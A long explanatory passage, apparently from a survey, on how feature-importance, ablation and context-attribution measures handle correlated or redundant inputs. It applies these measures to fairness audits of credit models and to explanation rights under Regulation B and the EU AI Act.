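When the condition holds, MinShap and LOCO are zero for the same features, so MinShap is preferable only if it performs better on limited data. The paper tests this using boosted trees, with 20 features, 3,000 cases and 100 repetitions. In a linear model with some interactions, the average overlap between the features selected in two repetitions was 0.98 for MinShap and 0.71 for LOCO (1 means identical selections). LOCO tended to select irrelevant features. Running LOCO on many random halves of the data and keeping the features it selected at least 80 percent of the time raised its overlap to 1.00 but took much longer.

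MinShap takes the smallest of many noisy estimates, which is usually too low. When a sample is too small for MinShap to find every relevant feature, trying more orders of arrival makes it miss more of them.

### Ten simulated mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues compared these and other methods on ten artificial mechanisms. Each had 18 features, of which six had a designed role and twelve were pure noise. They generated seven data sets at each of three sample sizes (50, 500 and 5,000). For each definition of irrelevance, they calculated the share of each method's total importance that went to features irrelevant by that definition.

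Methods that explain a model's predictions were given the true function instead of a trained model. Permutation importance therefore avoided the errors that trained models make on unusual inputs, and would probably do worse in ordinary use. LOCO, MinShap and SAGE (the error-based Shapley value) relied on their own trained models.

One mechanism paired each of three relevant features with a proxy, a noisy copy that had no effect on the outcome. Ranking features by their correlation with the outcome gave the proxies substantial importance, which is correct only under the marginal definition. The Lasso gave them none. Knockoffs also separated the proxies from the relevant features, more clearly as the sample grew. MinShap gave every feature zero, including the three relevant ones. Each relevant feature adds only a little once its proxy is known, and the minimum of the noisy estimates fell to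 zero.

Another mechanism had two chains of three features, with only the last feature in each chain entering the outcome directly. SAGE treated the earlier features as important, and Raskutti and colleagues judge that it did worse here than any other method. MinShap, working from the same subsets of features, gave the intermediate features a score of zero. MinShap was right by the functional, conditional and predictive definitions. But the earlier features influence the outcome through the later ones, so SAGE would have been more useful to a scientist looking for causes.

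The redundant pairs are harder to interpret. Both members of each pair entered the outcome with equal weight, and one was a slightly noisy copy of the other. Permutation importance gave the copies high scores, which is correct under the functional definition. The Lasso gave them zero. LOCO gave little importance to any member of a pair, because the other member could replace it. Estimation error gave the noise features LOCO scores of about the same size, so an analyst couldn't have found the signal from those scores alone.

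Raskutti and colleagues label the copies irrelevant by the conditional, predictive and causal definitions, but these labels are approximate at best. Each copy has some noise of its own, which also enters the outcome, so it adds a little information even when its partner is known. The causal label is harder to defend because, in the version with a continuous outcome, setting a copy one unit higher would raise the average outcome by 1.5. The scoring therefore overstates the error of a method that gives the copies some credit.

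Interactions were a problem even for measures that can detect them in theory. Dropping a relevant feature should raise the error in the XOR mechanism and in another that multiplies pairs of independent features, but LOCO largely missed the relevant features because its trained models hadn't learned the interactions. MinShap gave them all zero, as expected from the failure of null monotonicity. The MinShap paper reports good results on a model made entirely of interactions, but the features multiplied together there had correlations of 0.5 or 0.9, which makes each of them informative by itself.

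Real data showed similar disagreements. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of tumour in 461 samples, using 300 molecular measurements, and applied twelve methods. MinShap gave all 300 measurements a score of zero, although the forest predicted fairly well. The measurements were strongly correlated, and a typical one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match. The protein beta-catenin scored high on a method based on the model's slopes, because the forest's predicted probability changed sharply with it. The knockoff method gave no evidence that beta-catenin added information beyond the other measurements. A biologist who used either result alone to judge both whether the forest is sensitive to beta-catenin and whether the protein adds information would get one of those answers wrong.

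### Testing whether a small score is zero

Scores estimated from data are rarely exactly zero, so an analyst needs a rule for when a small score counts as zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that the usual t-test for permutation importance flags too many irrelevant features, especially under strong correlation, and they know of no fully valid replacement. Knockoffs are guaranteed to limit the expected share of conditionally irrelevant features among those selected. But the features left out may still be relevant, because a small sample may contain too little evidence to detect them.

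*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti et al., 2022) connects conditional Shapley values to tests of this kind. Its test applies to one prediction of a fixed classifier with outputs between 0 and 1. Given a set C of features that are already known, it tests whether also learning feature j changes the distribution of the output. The analyst draws the unknown features from their conditional distribution, once with j known and many times without it, and runs the classifier on each draw. The p-value is roughly the share of outputs without j that are at least as high as the output with j.

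The average difference between the outputs with and without j is the contribution of j to C in the Shapley formula. Teneggi and colleagues prove that, with many draws, a contribution γ limits the expected p-value:

$$E[p] \le 1 - \gamma, \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[p] \ge \gamma^2 \ \text{ if } \gamma < 0.$$

At the usual 5 percent level, we can expect a rejection if the contribution is above 0.95. We can expect no rejection if it is below about −0.22, but only because the test is designed to detect features that raise the output. To detect a feature that lowers it, the analyst can run the test on 1 − f. Contributions between −0.22 and 0.95, including zero, don't determine whether to expect a rejection. A contribution can be zero even when the distribution has changed, because learning a feature can make the output much more or less variable without changing its average.

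The same reasoning applies to the whole Shapley value φ. Combining the tests for every set C gives an expected p-value of at most 2(1 − φ), so φ must be at least 0.975 to expect a rejection at the 5 percent level. Teneggi and colleagues illustrate how demanding this is with a network that detects infected cells in blood images, treating each quadrant of an image as a feature. When one quadrant contained the only infected cell, its Shapley value was close to 1 and all eight of its tests rejected. When two quadrants contained infected cells, each got about 0.5. For one of them, Teneggi and colleagues report that four of the eight tests rejected, the four in which the other infected quadrant was hidden. The quadrant clearly affected the network's output, but a Shapley value of 0.5 only limits the expected p-value to at most 1, which is true of any p-value.

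A rejection doesn't prove that the model uses the feature either. The bank model that scores applicants on income alone doesn't use home ownership, but learning that an applicant owns a home raises the chance of the higher score from 50 to 80 percent. With enough draws, the test can reject for a feature that the model doesn't use.

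## What happens when words or parts of a neural network are removed?

Researchers who study language models often delete a sentence from a prompt, or overwrite the output of one network component, and record how the model's answer changes. This is ablation because the model stays fixed, whereas LOCO requires retraining. Dependence complicates the results here too, since two sentences may state the same fact and two components may do the same job.

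### Two inputs with the same job

Suppose f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2), both inputs equal 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so ablating one input at a time gives each a score of 0, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both orders of adding them. The first input added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

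The 0 for X1 means that X1 was not necessary, since the output would have been the same without it. X1 was still sufficient, because if both inputs are at 0, restoring X1 alone brings the output back to 1. The 0.5 is a reasonable share for X1 when the purpose is to divide credit. *MaxShapley* (2025), which credits the sources behind an AI search engine's answers, uses full Shapley values as its reference. The zeros are more useful to an engineer deciding which parts of a network to delete, as long as she recalculates them after each deletion.

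### What to put in a component's place

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes the information at each word. Every component adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total called the residual stream, and the network computes the probabilities of the next word from the final total. Later layers need some numbers from every component, so a researcher who removes an attention head has to choose a replacement for its output.

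Zero ablation replaces an attention head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output. Both use fixed baselines, as in a baseline Shapley value. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a randomly chosen input, which is effectively a draw from the marginal distribution. Counterfactual ablation is closer to a conditional draw, because it uses the head's output on a prompt that differs only in the detail under study.

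Whether a redundant component looks important can depend on the value that replaces it. Suppose that two components always output the same number, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network outputs the larger of the two. Setting the first component to 0 never changes the network's output, because the second still outputs the original number. Setting it to its mean of 0.5 raises the network's output from 0 to 0.5 in half of all cases, so the average squared change is 0.125. Resampling it raises the network's output from 0 to 1 in a quarter of cases, so the average squared change is 0.25.

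In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of harm that a replacement can do. Deletion removes information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may conflict with the output of other components. In the example, deletion does no harm because the second component carries the same information, so the scores of 0.125 and 0.25 come entirely from spoofing. They propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average. In the example that constant is 0 (any negative number would work equally well), and for a linear model under squared error it is the mean.

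They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the optimal ablation score was 11 percent of the zero ablation score, 33 percent of the mean ablation score and 18 percent of the resample ablation score. Optimal ablation can't give a higher score than these methods, since it uses the least harmful replacement, but the size of the gap suggests that the usual scores mostly measure spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

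The replacement also matters in the search for circuits, which are small sets of connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task when the researcher ablates everything else. Li and Janson found that circuits of 1,000 connections had 32 percent less remaining error under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 88 percent less than under resampling. Newer methods learn which components to keep. One of them, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a search for the smallest circuit in the max example would keep one input and discard the other, so a component's absence from a circuit doesn't show that it was inactive.

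Replacing part of a network's internal state, like shuffling a column in a table, can create combinations that never occur naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping coordinates between natural states can produce a state outside the region they fill, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They also measured three common kinds of intervention on real networks, and all three moved the internal states away from their natural distribution.

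An unnatural state does no harm if the later layers produce the same result from it. Otherwise it can give the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues describe a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B and has one hidden unit that stays at zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B state changes the output to A, which seems to confirm that the network uses this difference. For one of the two B states, however, the change comes entirely from that hidden unit. Even the average of the two natural A states does not produce the output A, so an average can be just as unnatural as a random replacement.

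Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by training the intervention to stay close to natural states that have the intended properties. In a simulation, this reduced the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating silent units but does not rule it out.

### Later components that compensate

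Ablating one component can also change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted word, the score that the network converts into a probability. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would have been at least as large if the later layers needed the ablated layer's output.

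The experiment removed a layer by replacing its output on each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, with its outputs on 15 other prompts. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often added more to the logit of the most likely word, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the size of the compensation.

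Earlier work had found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small and suggested that they came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name into the answer. Two later heads that normally suppress such copying accounted for 39 percent of the repair.

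Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when ablating single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for several of their models. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in models of many sizes, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

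Some of this repair occurs because the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could explain about 30 percent of self-repair. How often the divisor falls depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell in 91 percent of cases under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all cases under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had been supporting that word.

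Self-repair shows a limit of every score based on ablation results. Suppose X2 is a backup that contributes only when X1 is missing. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Ablating max(x1, x2) gives the same results, so any score computed from them is the same in both cases. The Shapley formula gives the backup a score of 0.5, although X2 added nothing to the original output. Measuring direct effects in the intact network would reveal the difference, since X1 adds 1 and X2 adds 0. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acted or to the parts that would have compensated, and suggest that theories of actual causality, which concern the causes of particular events, might help.

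### Deleting sentences from a prompt

Many chatbots retrieve documents, add them to the prompt and answer from them. Context attribution tries to find which passages led to a given statement in the answer. The simplest method deletes one passage at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score of passage $c_i$ as

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X),$$

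where Y is the answer, X the question and C the set of passages. The score is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer. Running the model again for each passage is slow for long prompts, but *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) proves that, under a stability condition, an algorithm can estimate all the scores to a chosen accuracy with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

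Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, imagine a prompt which says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" means John instead. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that replacing words with numerical baselines, such as zeros or averages, can insert unnatural signals, and uses a special mask token instead. That seems safe for a model trained to fill in masked words, but less so for a model that rarely saw the token in training.

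Duplicates are common in this setting. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, calls it unrealistic to assume that documents are independent, because documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap. If two passages each contain the answer, deleting either one changes little. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* also describes a rule that uses the scores to decide whether the model relied on a passage or on what it had learned in training. If no deletion lowers the probability of the answer, the rule attributes everything to training, so it could do this even when the model had copied the answer from one of two identical passages.

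### Masking many subsets

ContextCite deletes many random subsets of sentences instead of one sentence at a time, giving each sentence an even chance of staying in. The analyst records the probability of the original answer after each deletion, converts it to log odds, and fits a surrogate model, a Lasso, that predicts the log odds from which sentences remained. The model's weights are the attribution scores. The method needs few runs when only a few sentences matter, and in one example 32 were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it consistently matched or outperformed deleting one sentence at a time. When they planted a malicious instruction in the prompt, it ranked that instruction first more than 95 percent of the time.

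Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that a linear surrogate fails when many sentences contain the same information. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of n copies remains and 0 otherwise. The table's third column gives each copy's weight in a linear surrogate fitted without a Lasso penalty to unlimited random subsets, and the last column gives the share of the output's variance that the surrogate explains.

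| Copies | Deleting one | Surrogate weight | Shapley value | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 43% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 1% |

With two copies, the surrogate gives each the same credit as the Shapley formula does. With ten, its weights are close to zero, because a random subset leaves out all ten only once in 1,024 tries. An analyst who used 32 subsets would probably never see the answer change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate on some extra deletions, but with ten copies this would miss the problem, because the answer would hardly ever change in the test either.

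*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adds interactions to the surrogate. For two copies, if v1 and v2 each equal 1 when its copy remains and 0 when it is missing, the output is exactly v1 + v2 − v1v2. The coefficient of −1 on the product shows that the copies are redundant. In an image of a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found negative interactions between different parts of the dog and a positive one between the dog and the ball. Interactions also matter in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" make sense only together.

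A thousand-word prompt has about half a million pairs of words, and far more combinations of three or more, which is too many to test one by one. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, which lets it identify the few large interactions from the pattern of outputs. On long inputs, its surrogate predicted the effects of random masks up to 20 percent better than methods without interactions, but it needed tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold by fitting boosted trees to the masked outputs and extracting the interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions usually come with interactions among fewer of the same words.

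Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX on attention heads. By including interactions, they could remove more heads than with a Lasso while preserving performance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that interactions are unnecessary for finding the heads that a model needs for mathematics. Its simpler method, with 300 runs over all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs. However, ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because it searched only 96 heads and had a tenth of its original budget. A linear method may well be enough for a task that depends on a few heads without backups.

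Adding interactions doesn't solve the problem of ten copies. In the form that SPEX uses, the output then consists of 1,023 effects of equal size, each about 0.001. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail without a small number of large effects. The random masks would also still almost never remove all ten copies.

### Finding the copies first

The remaining option is to identify the copies and delete them together. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents with charts, tables and text. In one benchmark, 19.5 percent of the test questions depended on a fact that the document also stated somewhere outside the location marked as correct. They took the questions of this kind that a model had answered correctly, masked the marked location, and then masked every known copy. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly.

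| Model | Marked location masked | All known copies masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

Each row is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the drop is large for every model. An auditor who masked only the marked location would often wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on the document. When a program identified the copies, masking them closed 78 percent of the gap between masking one location and masking all locations.

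Even this does not show which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two regions state the same fact, no combination of masks can show which one the model relied on. Attribution methods still have to assign the credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds near-duplicate passages to prompts and checks whether a method splits the credit among them or gives it to a single representative. Crediting a single representative leaves the reader fewer sources to check, but it is no better evidence of which passage the model used.

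*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well deletion identifies the source a model actually used for a claim, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.51 on the one model tested. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, so deleting the source it used lowers the claim's probability only slightly.

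## Which measure answers which oversight question?

People ask different questions about a model, and a measure that suits one question can give a badly wrong answer to another. An auditor who deletes a passage from a prompt wants to know what the model used to write its answer. A regulator may ask whether a lender's scores differ between ethnic groups, and a developer may want to stop paying for an input that seems to add little. Rejected applicants usually want to know what to do next.

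| Question | Suitable measure | Main assumption | Likely mistake with another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model use this input? | Changing the input alone, or marginal Shapley values, over many cases | The cases include those in which the model would respond | Conditional Shapley values credit unused inputs. LOCO and conditional permutation importance can give zero to an input that the model uses. |
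| Do its outputs carry information about a protected attribute that it was not given? | Comparing outputs across groups | The auditor knows the attribute for the test cases | A marginal Shapley value of zero does not rule out a proxy. |
| Can the developer drop the input without losing accuracy? | LOCO, for single inputs and for groups | The population and the training method stay the same | Permutation importance ignores what a retrained model could recover from other inputs. |
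| What could a rejected applicant change? | A search for feasible changes that reverse the decision | The adviser knows how each change would affect the other inputs | Shapley values can point to features that she can't change, or that wouldn't help. |
| Will the model fail if a correlation breaks in deployment? | Error on data without the correlation, or permutation importance of the proxy | The real causes keep their relation to the outcome | LOCO and conditional permutation importance keep the correlation intact. |
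| What drives the outcome in the population? | An experiment, or an effect estimated from a causal graph | The experiment is sound, or the graph is correct | Attributions for a predictive model can credit proxies that have no effect. |

### An audit for age

Suppose X1 in the running example is the length of an applicant's credit history and X2 is her age, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Their correlation is still 0.9, and an auditor treats age as a protected attribute. Model A scores applicants using credit history as its only input. Model B gives credit history and age equal weight. Repayment depends on credit history and noise.

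To find out whether a model uses age, the auditor can change the age entry, leave the credit history alone and run the model again. One extra standard deviation of age adds 0.5 to Model B's score and nothing to Model A's. The marginal Shapley values for an applicant at (1, 1) agree, giving age 0.5 under B and 0 under A. A zero for a few applicants would be weak evidence that a model ignores age, since it might use age only for people with almost no credit history. The auditor should try many cases, including unusual ones. A developer who wants a model to look fair can also manipulate explanations built on unrealistic inputs.

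Young and old applicants tend to get different scores from Model A, even though its value for age is zero. The scores have a correlation of 0.90 with age, compared with 0.97 for Model B. The conditional Shapley value of age at (1, 1) reflects this association and is 0.45 under Model A. Together, the zero and the 0.45 show that Model A makes no direct use of age but that credit history acts as a proxy for it. The 0.45 alone would not show this, since the conditional value under Model B is similar, at 0.5.

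LOCO and conditional permutation importance lead to the opposite mistake. Both give age a score of zero in the audit of Model B, although B puts half its weight on age. An auditor who took these zeros to mean that B ignores age would approve a model that directly penalises young applicants.

The zeros are still useful because they show that age adds nothing to the predictions once the bank knows an applicant's credit history, so the bank can't defend using age on grounds of accuracy. If it dropped age and retrained, it could get Model A, whose error is 0.05 lower. When a model uses a protected attribute, a LOCO score of zero for that attribute strengthens the case against the model.

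### Comparing the outputs

Conditional Shapley values can suggest that a proxy is at work, as Chen and colleagues propose, but they are not an exact test for one. Suppose the bank wants scores that are unrelated to age. It could use Model C, f(x) = x1 − 0.9x2, which compares each applicant's credit history with the average for her age. Model C's scores are independent of age, yet the conditional Shapley value of age at (1, 1) is −0.045, because someone who knows only the credit history expects a score of 0.19, and learning the age lowers this to 0.10.

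The conditional value can also miss a real dependence. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, give an example in which X1 is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the protected attribute is its square, and the model uses only X1. If f(x) = x1, the average output is zero in both groups, so the protected attribute gets a conditional value of zero in every case, and its marginal value is zero as well. But the scores are −1 or 1 in one group and −2 or 2 in the other. If the bank lent to everyone who scored above 1.5, it would accept half of the second group and nobody from the first.

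Comparing the outputs directly avoids both mistakes if the auditor compares whole distributions, or approval rates at the bank's actual threshold, as well as averages. The auditor needs to know the protected attribute of the people in the test data, which a lender that never asked for it may not have. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It lets the providers and users of AI systems process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias, but only in exceptional cases and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

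Small groups are another difficulty. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that fixed thresholds often flag differences that are only noise. The four-fifths rule, for example, flags a group whose approval rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. If the true rate is 50 percent for everyone and the comparison group is large, a group of ten applicants would fall below the threshold by chance about 17 percent of the time. Ferrara instead uses statistical tests that account for group size and show when a group is too small for the auditor to conclude anything.

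A difference in outputs may also have an explanation that the auditor accepts. Ferrara describes a test for rankings that removes from both the ranking and the protected attribute whatever the legitimate features explain, then checks whether the remainders are associated. The test needs only the inputs and the ranking, not the scoring formula. If credit history counts as legitimate, Model B fails this test and Model A passes, because Model A gives applicants with the same credit history the same score whatever their age. But the result depends on which features count as legitimate. Someone who thinks it is unfair to require a long credit history of young people would not accept that the test clears Model A.

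### Do explanations differ between groups?

Two groups can have the same distribution of scores for different reasons. In another of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the score is the sum of two features. One group averages 2 on X1 and −2 on X2, and the other averages the reverse. Both groups have the same distribution of scores but different distributions of marginal Shapley values, because X1 raises most scores in one group and lowers most in the other.

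Mougan and colleagues define "equal treatment" as independence between a person's Shapley values and the protected attribute. This is stricter than requiring equal outputs, because a person's Shapley values add up to their score minus the average score, so if the values are independent of the attribute, the score must be too. To test for equal treatment, they train a second model, called an inspector, to predict the protected attribute from the Shapley values of the other features. They measure its success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If treatment is equal by their definition, the AUC is 0.5.

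They tested the inspector on 10,000 simulated cases with three features, one of them correlated with the protected attribute. When the outcome depended on that feature, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When the outcome did not depend on it, the AUC stayed near 0.5, while classifiers that used the raw features gave false positives. This is an advantage over looking for proxies in the data alone, because a proxy does no harm if the model ignores it.

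Mougan and colleagues trained models to predict income from American census data and compared pairs of racial groups. The Shapley values identified people's groups better than the predictions did. This is partly true by construction, because the Shapley values sum to the prediction, up to a constant, and so carry at least as much information. The more useful result is that education contributed strongly to the differences between groups, while weekly working hours contributed less.

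"Equal treatment" is a questionable name for what the inspector tests. A marginal Shapley value depends on how far a feature is from its average, so a linear model fails the test whenever a feature it uses is distributed differently in the two groups, even if it applies the same formula to everyone. Ferrara, who worked with Mougan on the method, writes that an inspector that beats chance proves the model treats the groups differently. That is true only in the sense that different features move the two groups' scores.

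Suppose the audit for age has to separate applicants of above-average age from the rest using only the Shapley value of credit history, not that of age itself. The value for credit history is x1 under Models A and C and x1/2 under Model B. Halving every value doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC is about 0.94 for all three models. The inspector therefore can't tell a model that uses age against young applicants from one that ignores age or one that corrects for it.

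An AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove equal treatment either, because the inspector may be too simple. Mougan and colleagues use logistic regression, which would have an AUC of 0.5 in their example with the squared feature because it can learn that high values of X1 indicate one group, but not that values far from zero do.

### Fairness criteria and kinds of irrelevance

Most formal definitions of fairness require a protected attribute to be irrelevant to the prediction in some sense. Raskutti and colleagues match several of these fairness definitions to their own definitions of irrelevance, replacing the true outcome with the model's prediction. The last three columns of the table show which fairness criteria Models A, B and C meet, assuming that age influences credit history and that the two have no hidden common cause.

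| Criterion | Requirement | Kind of irrelevance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The prediction is independent of the attribute | Marginal | No | No | Yes |
| Equalized odds | The prediction is independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome | Conditional | No | No | No |
| Individual fairness | The prediction does not change with the attribute when the other inputs stay fixed | Functional | Yes | No | No |
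| Counterfactual fairness | Setting the attribute to another value does not change the distribution of predictions | Causal | No | No | Yes |

Model A fails equalized odds even though it is the best predictor and ignores age. An applicant's outcome depends on luck as well as credit history, so people with the same outcome can have different credit histories, and older people tend to have longer ones. If luck is modeled as noise with a variance of 1, the correlation between A's score and age is still about 0.83 among applicants with the same outcome. A weaker criterion, equality of opportunity, makes the comparison only among people with the good outcome, such as borrowers who repaid.

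An auditor can test equalized odds directly by comparing predictions between groups among people with the same true outcome. Raskutti and colleagues call equalized odds a form of conditional irrelevance, but LOCO and conditional permutation importance do not test it because they measure how a feature relates to the true outcome when the other features are held fixed.

The table uses a narrow version of individual fairness. The usual version requires similar predictions for similar people, who can differ in more than the protected attribute. The counterfactual criterion is also weaker than the usual one, which compares each person's prediction with the one they would have received if their protected attribute had been different. Raskutti and colleagues compare only the distributions across the population, so changes in opposite directions for different people can cancel out.

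Counterfactual fairness also depends on the causal graph. If a hidden common cause explained the whole correlation between age and credit history, changing a person's age would not change their credit history. Model A would then meet the criterion and Model C would fail it, even though the models and data were the same.

Raskutti and colleagues suggest detecting proxies by testing whether a feature adds information about the protected attribute beyond what the other features contain. This test has the same weakness as LOCO. If the data contain two copies of a proxy, neither adds information beyond the other, so both would pass. An auditor should therefore test correlated features as a group.

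None of the three models meets all four criteria, though a constant score would, but it would be useless. Raskutti and colleagues connect this failure to earlier proofs that a model can't, in general, satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Model C achieves demographic parity only by taking age as an input, and its average squared error is 0.81 higher than Model A's. A law that forbids any use of age would rule out Model C, and a law that requires equal approval rates might rule out Model A.

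### What could a rejected applicant change?

The reasons for a refusal can differ from the changes that would reverse it. Age may be a true reason for a low score under Model B, but nobody can change their age.

Suppose again that X1 is income and X2 is home value, and that the bank uses Model B and lends to people who score at least 0. An applicant with an average income and a home value one standard deviation below average, at (0, −1), scores −0.5. Her marginal Shapley values are 0 for income and −0.5 for home value, so they attribute her low score entirely to her home value. Yet she would qualify with the same home value if her income rose by one standard deviation. Income gets no credit because hers is average, and the Shapley value measures how far a feature has moved the score from the average, not how far changing the feature could move it.

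How much her income must rise also depends on what else would change with it. If income influences home value, so that one extra standard deviation of income eventually adds 0.9 to home value, a rise of about 0.53 is enough. If family wealth causes the correlation, she needs the full 1. Advising her well therefore requires a causal graph as well as the model.

Conditional Shapley values would be a worse guide, because they can assign importance to inputs the model doesn't use. A better method than either is to search the model for the easiest changes that would reverse the decision, exclude the impossible ones, and work out how each of the rest would affect the other inputs. The adviser should also check whether a change would make repayment more likely, because the bank might remove an input that has no effect on repayment, such as home value, before she applies again.

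### Legal duties to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle rejected applicants to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Those reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must therefore name factors that its model used and that counted against the applicant, but it does not have to say what the applicant could change. If a lender used Model A and gave home value as a reason because of its conditional Shapley value, it would be naming a factor it had never scored.

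Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, and its official commentary accepts several. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. For a linear score, that difference is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Another compares the applicant only with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, which changes the baseline and could change the order of her reasons.

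The European Union's AI Act contains a broader right. Under *Article 86*, as set out by the AI Act Service Desk, a person affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the right covers credit scoring.

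Article 86 does not name a method either. Explaining the system's role means describing the procedure, such as whether a loan officer could overrule the score, and no importance measure can provide that. Explaining the main elements of the decision is closer to identifying which inputs the model relied on in this case. Marginal Shapley values suit that purpose better than conditional ones, although the article leaves room for other kinds of explanation.

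The right has little practical effect yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation of July 2026 left Article 86 unchanged. But that regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For credit scoring and the other uses in the same list, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. A timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same date. According to a Council of the EU note written when the postponement was still a proposal, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Most systems already in use when the rules start will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, so a bank that keeps an old scoring model may not owe these explanations even in 2028.

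Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, this may limit the article's practical impact, because the data protection regulation contains an equivalent right.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, including discriminatory ones. An explanation of a single decision is poorly suited to that. Under Model A, a young applicant would learn, correctly, that her credit history was too short and that the bank did not use her age. To find out that young people generally get lower scores, she would need the scores and ages of many applicants, which Article 86 does not give her.

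### When a correlation breaks

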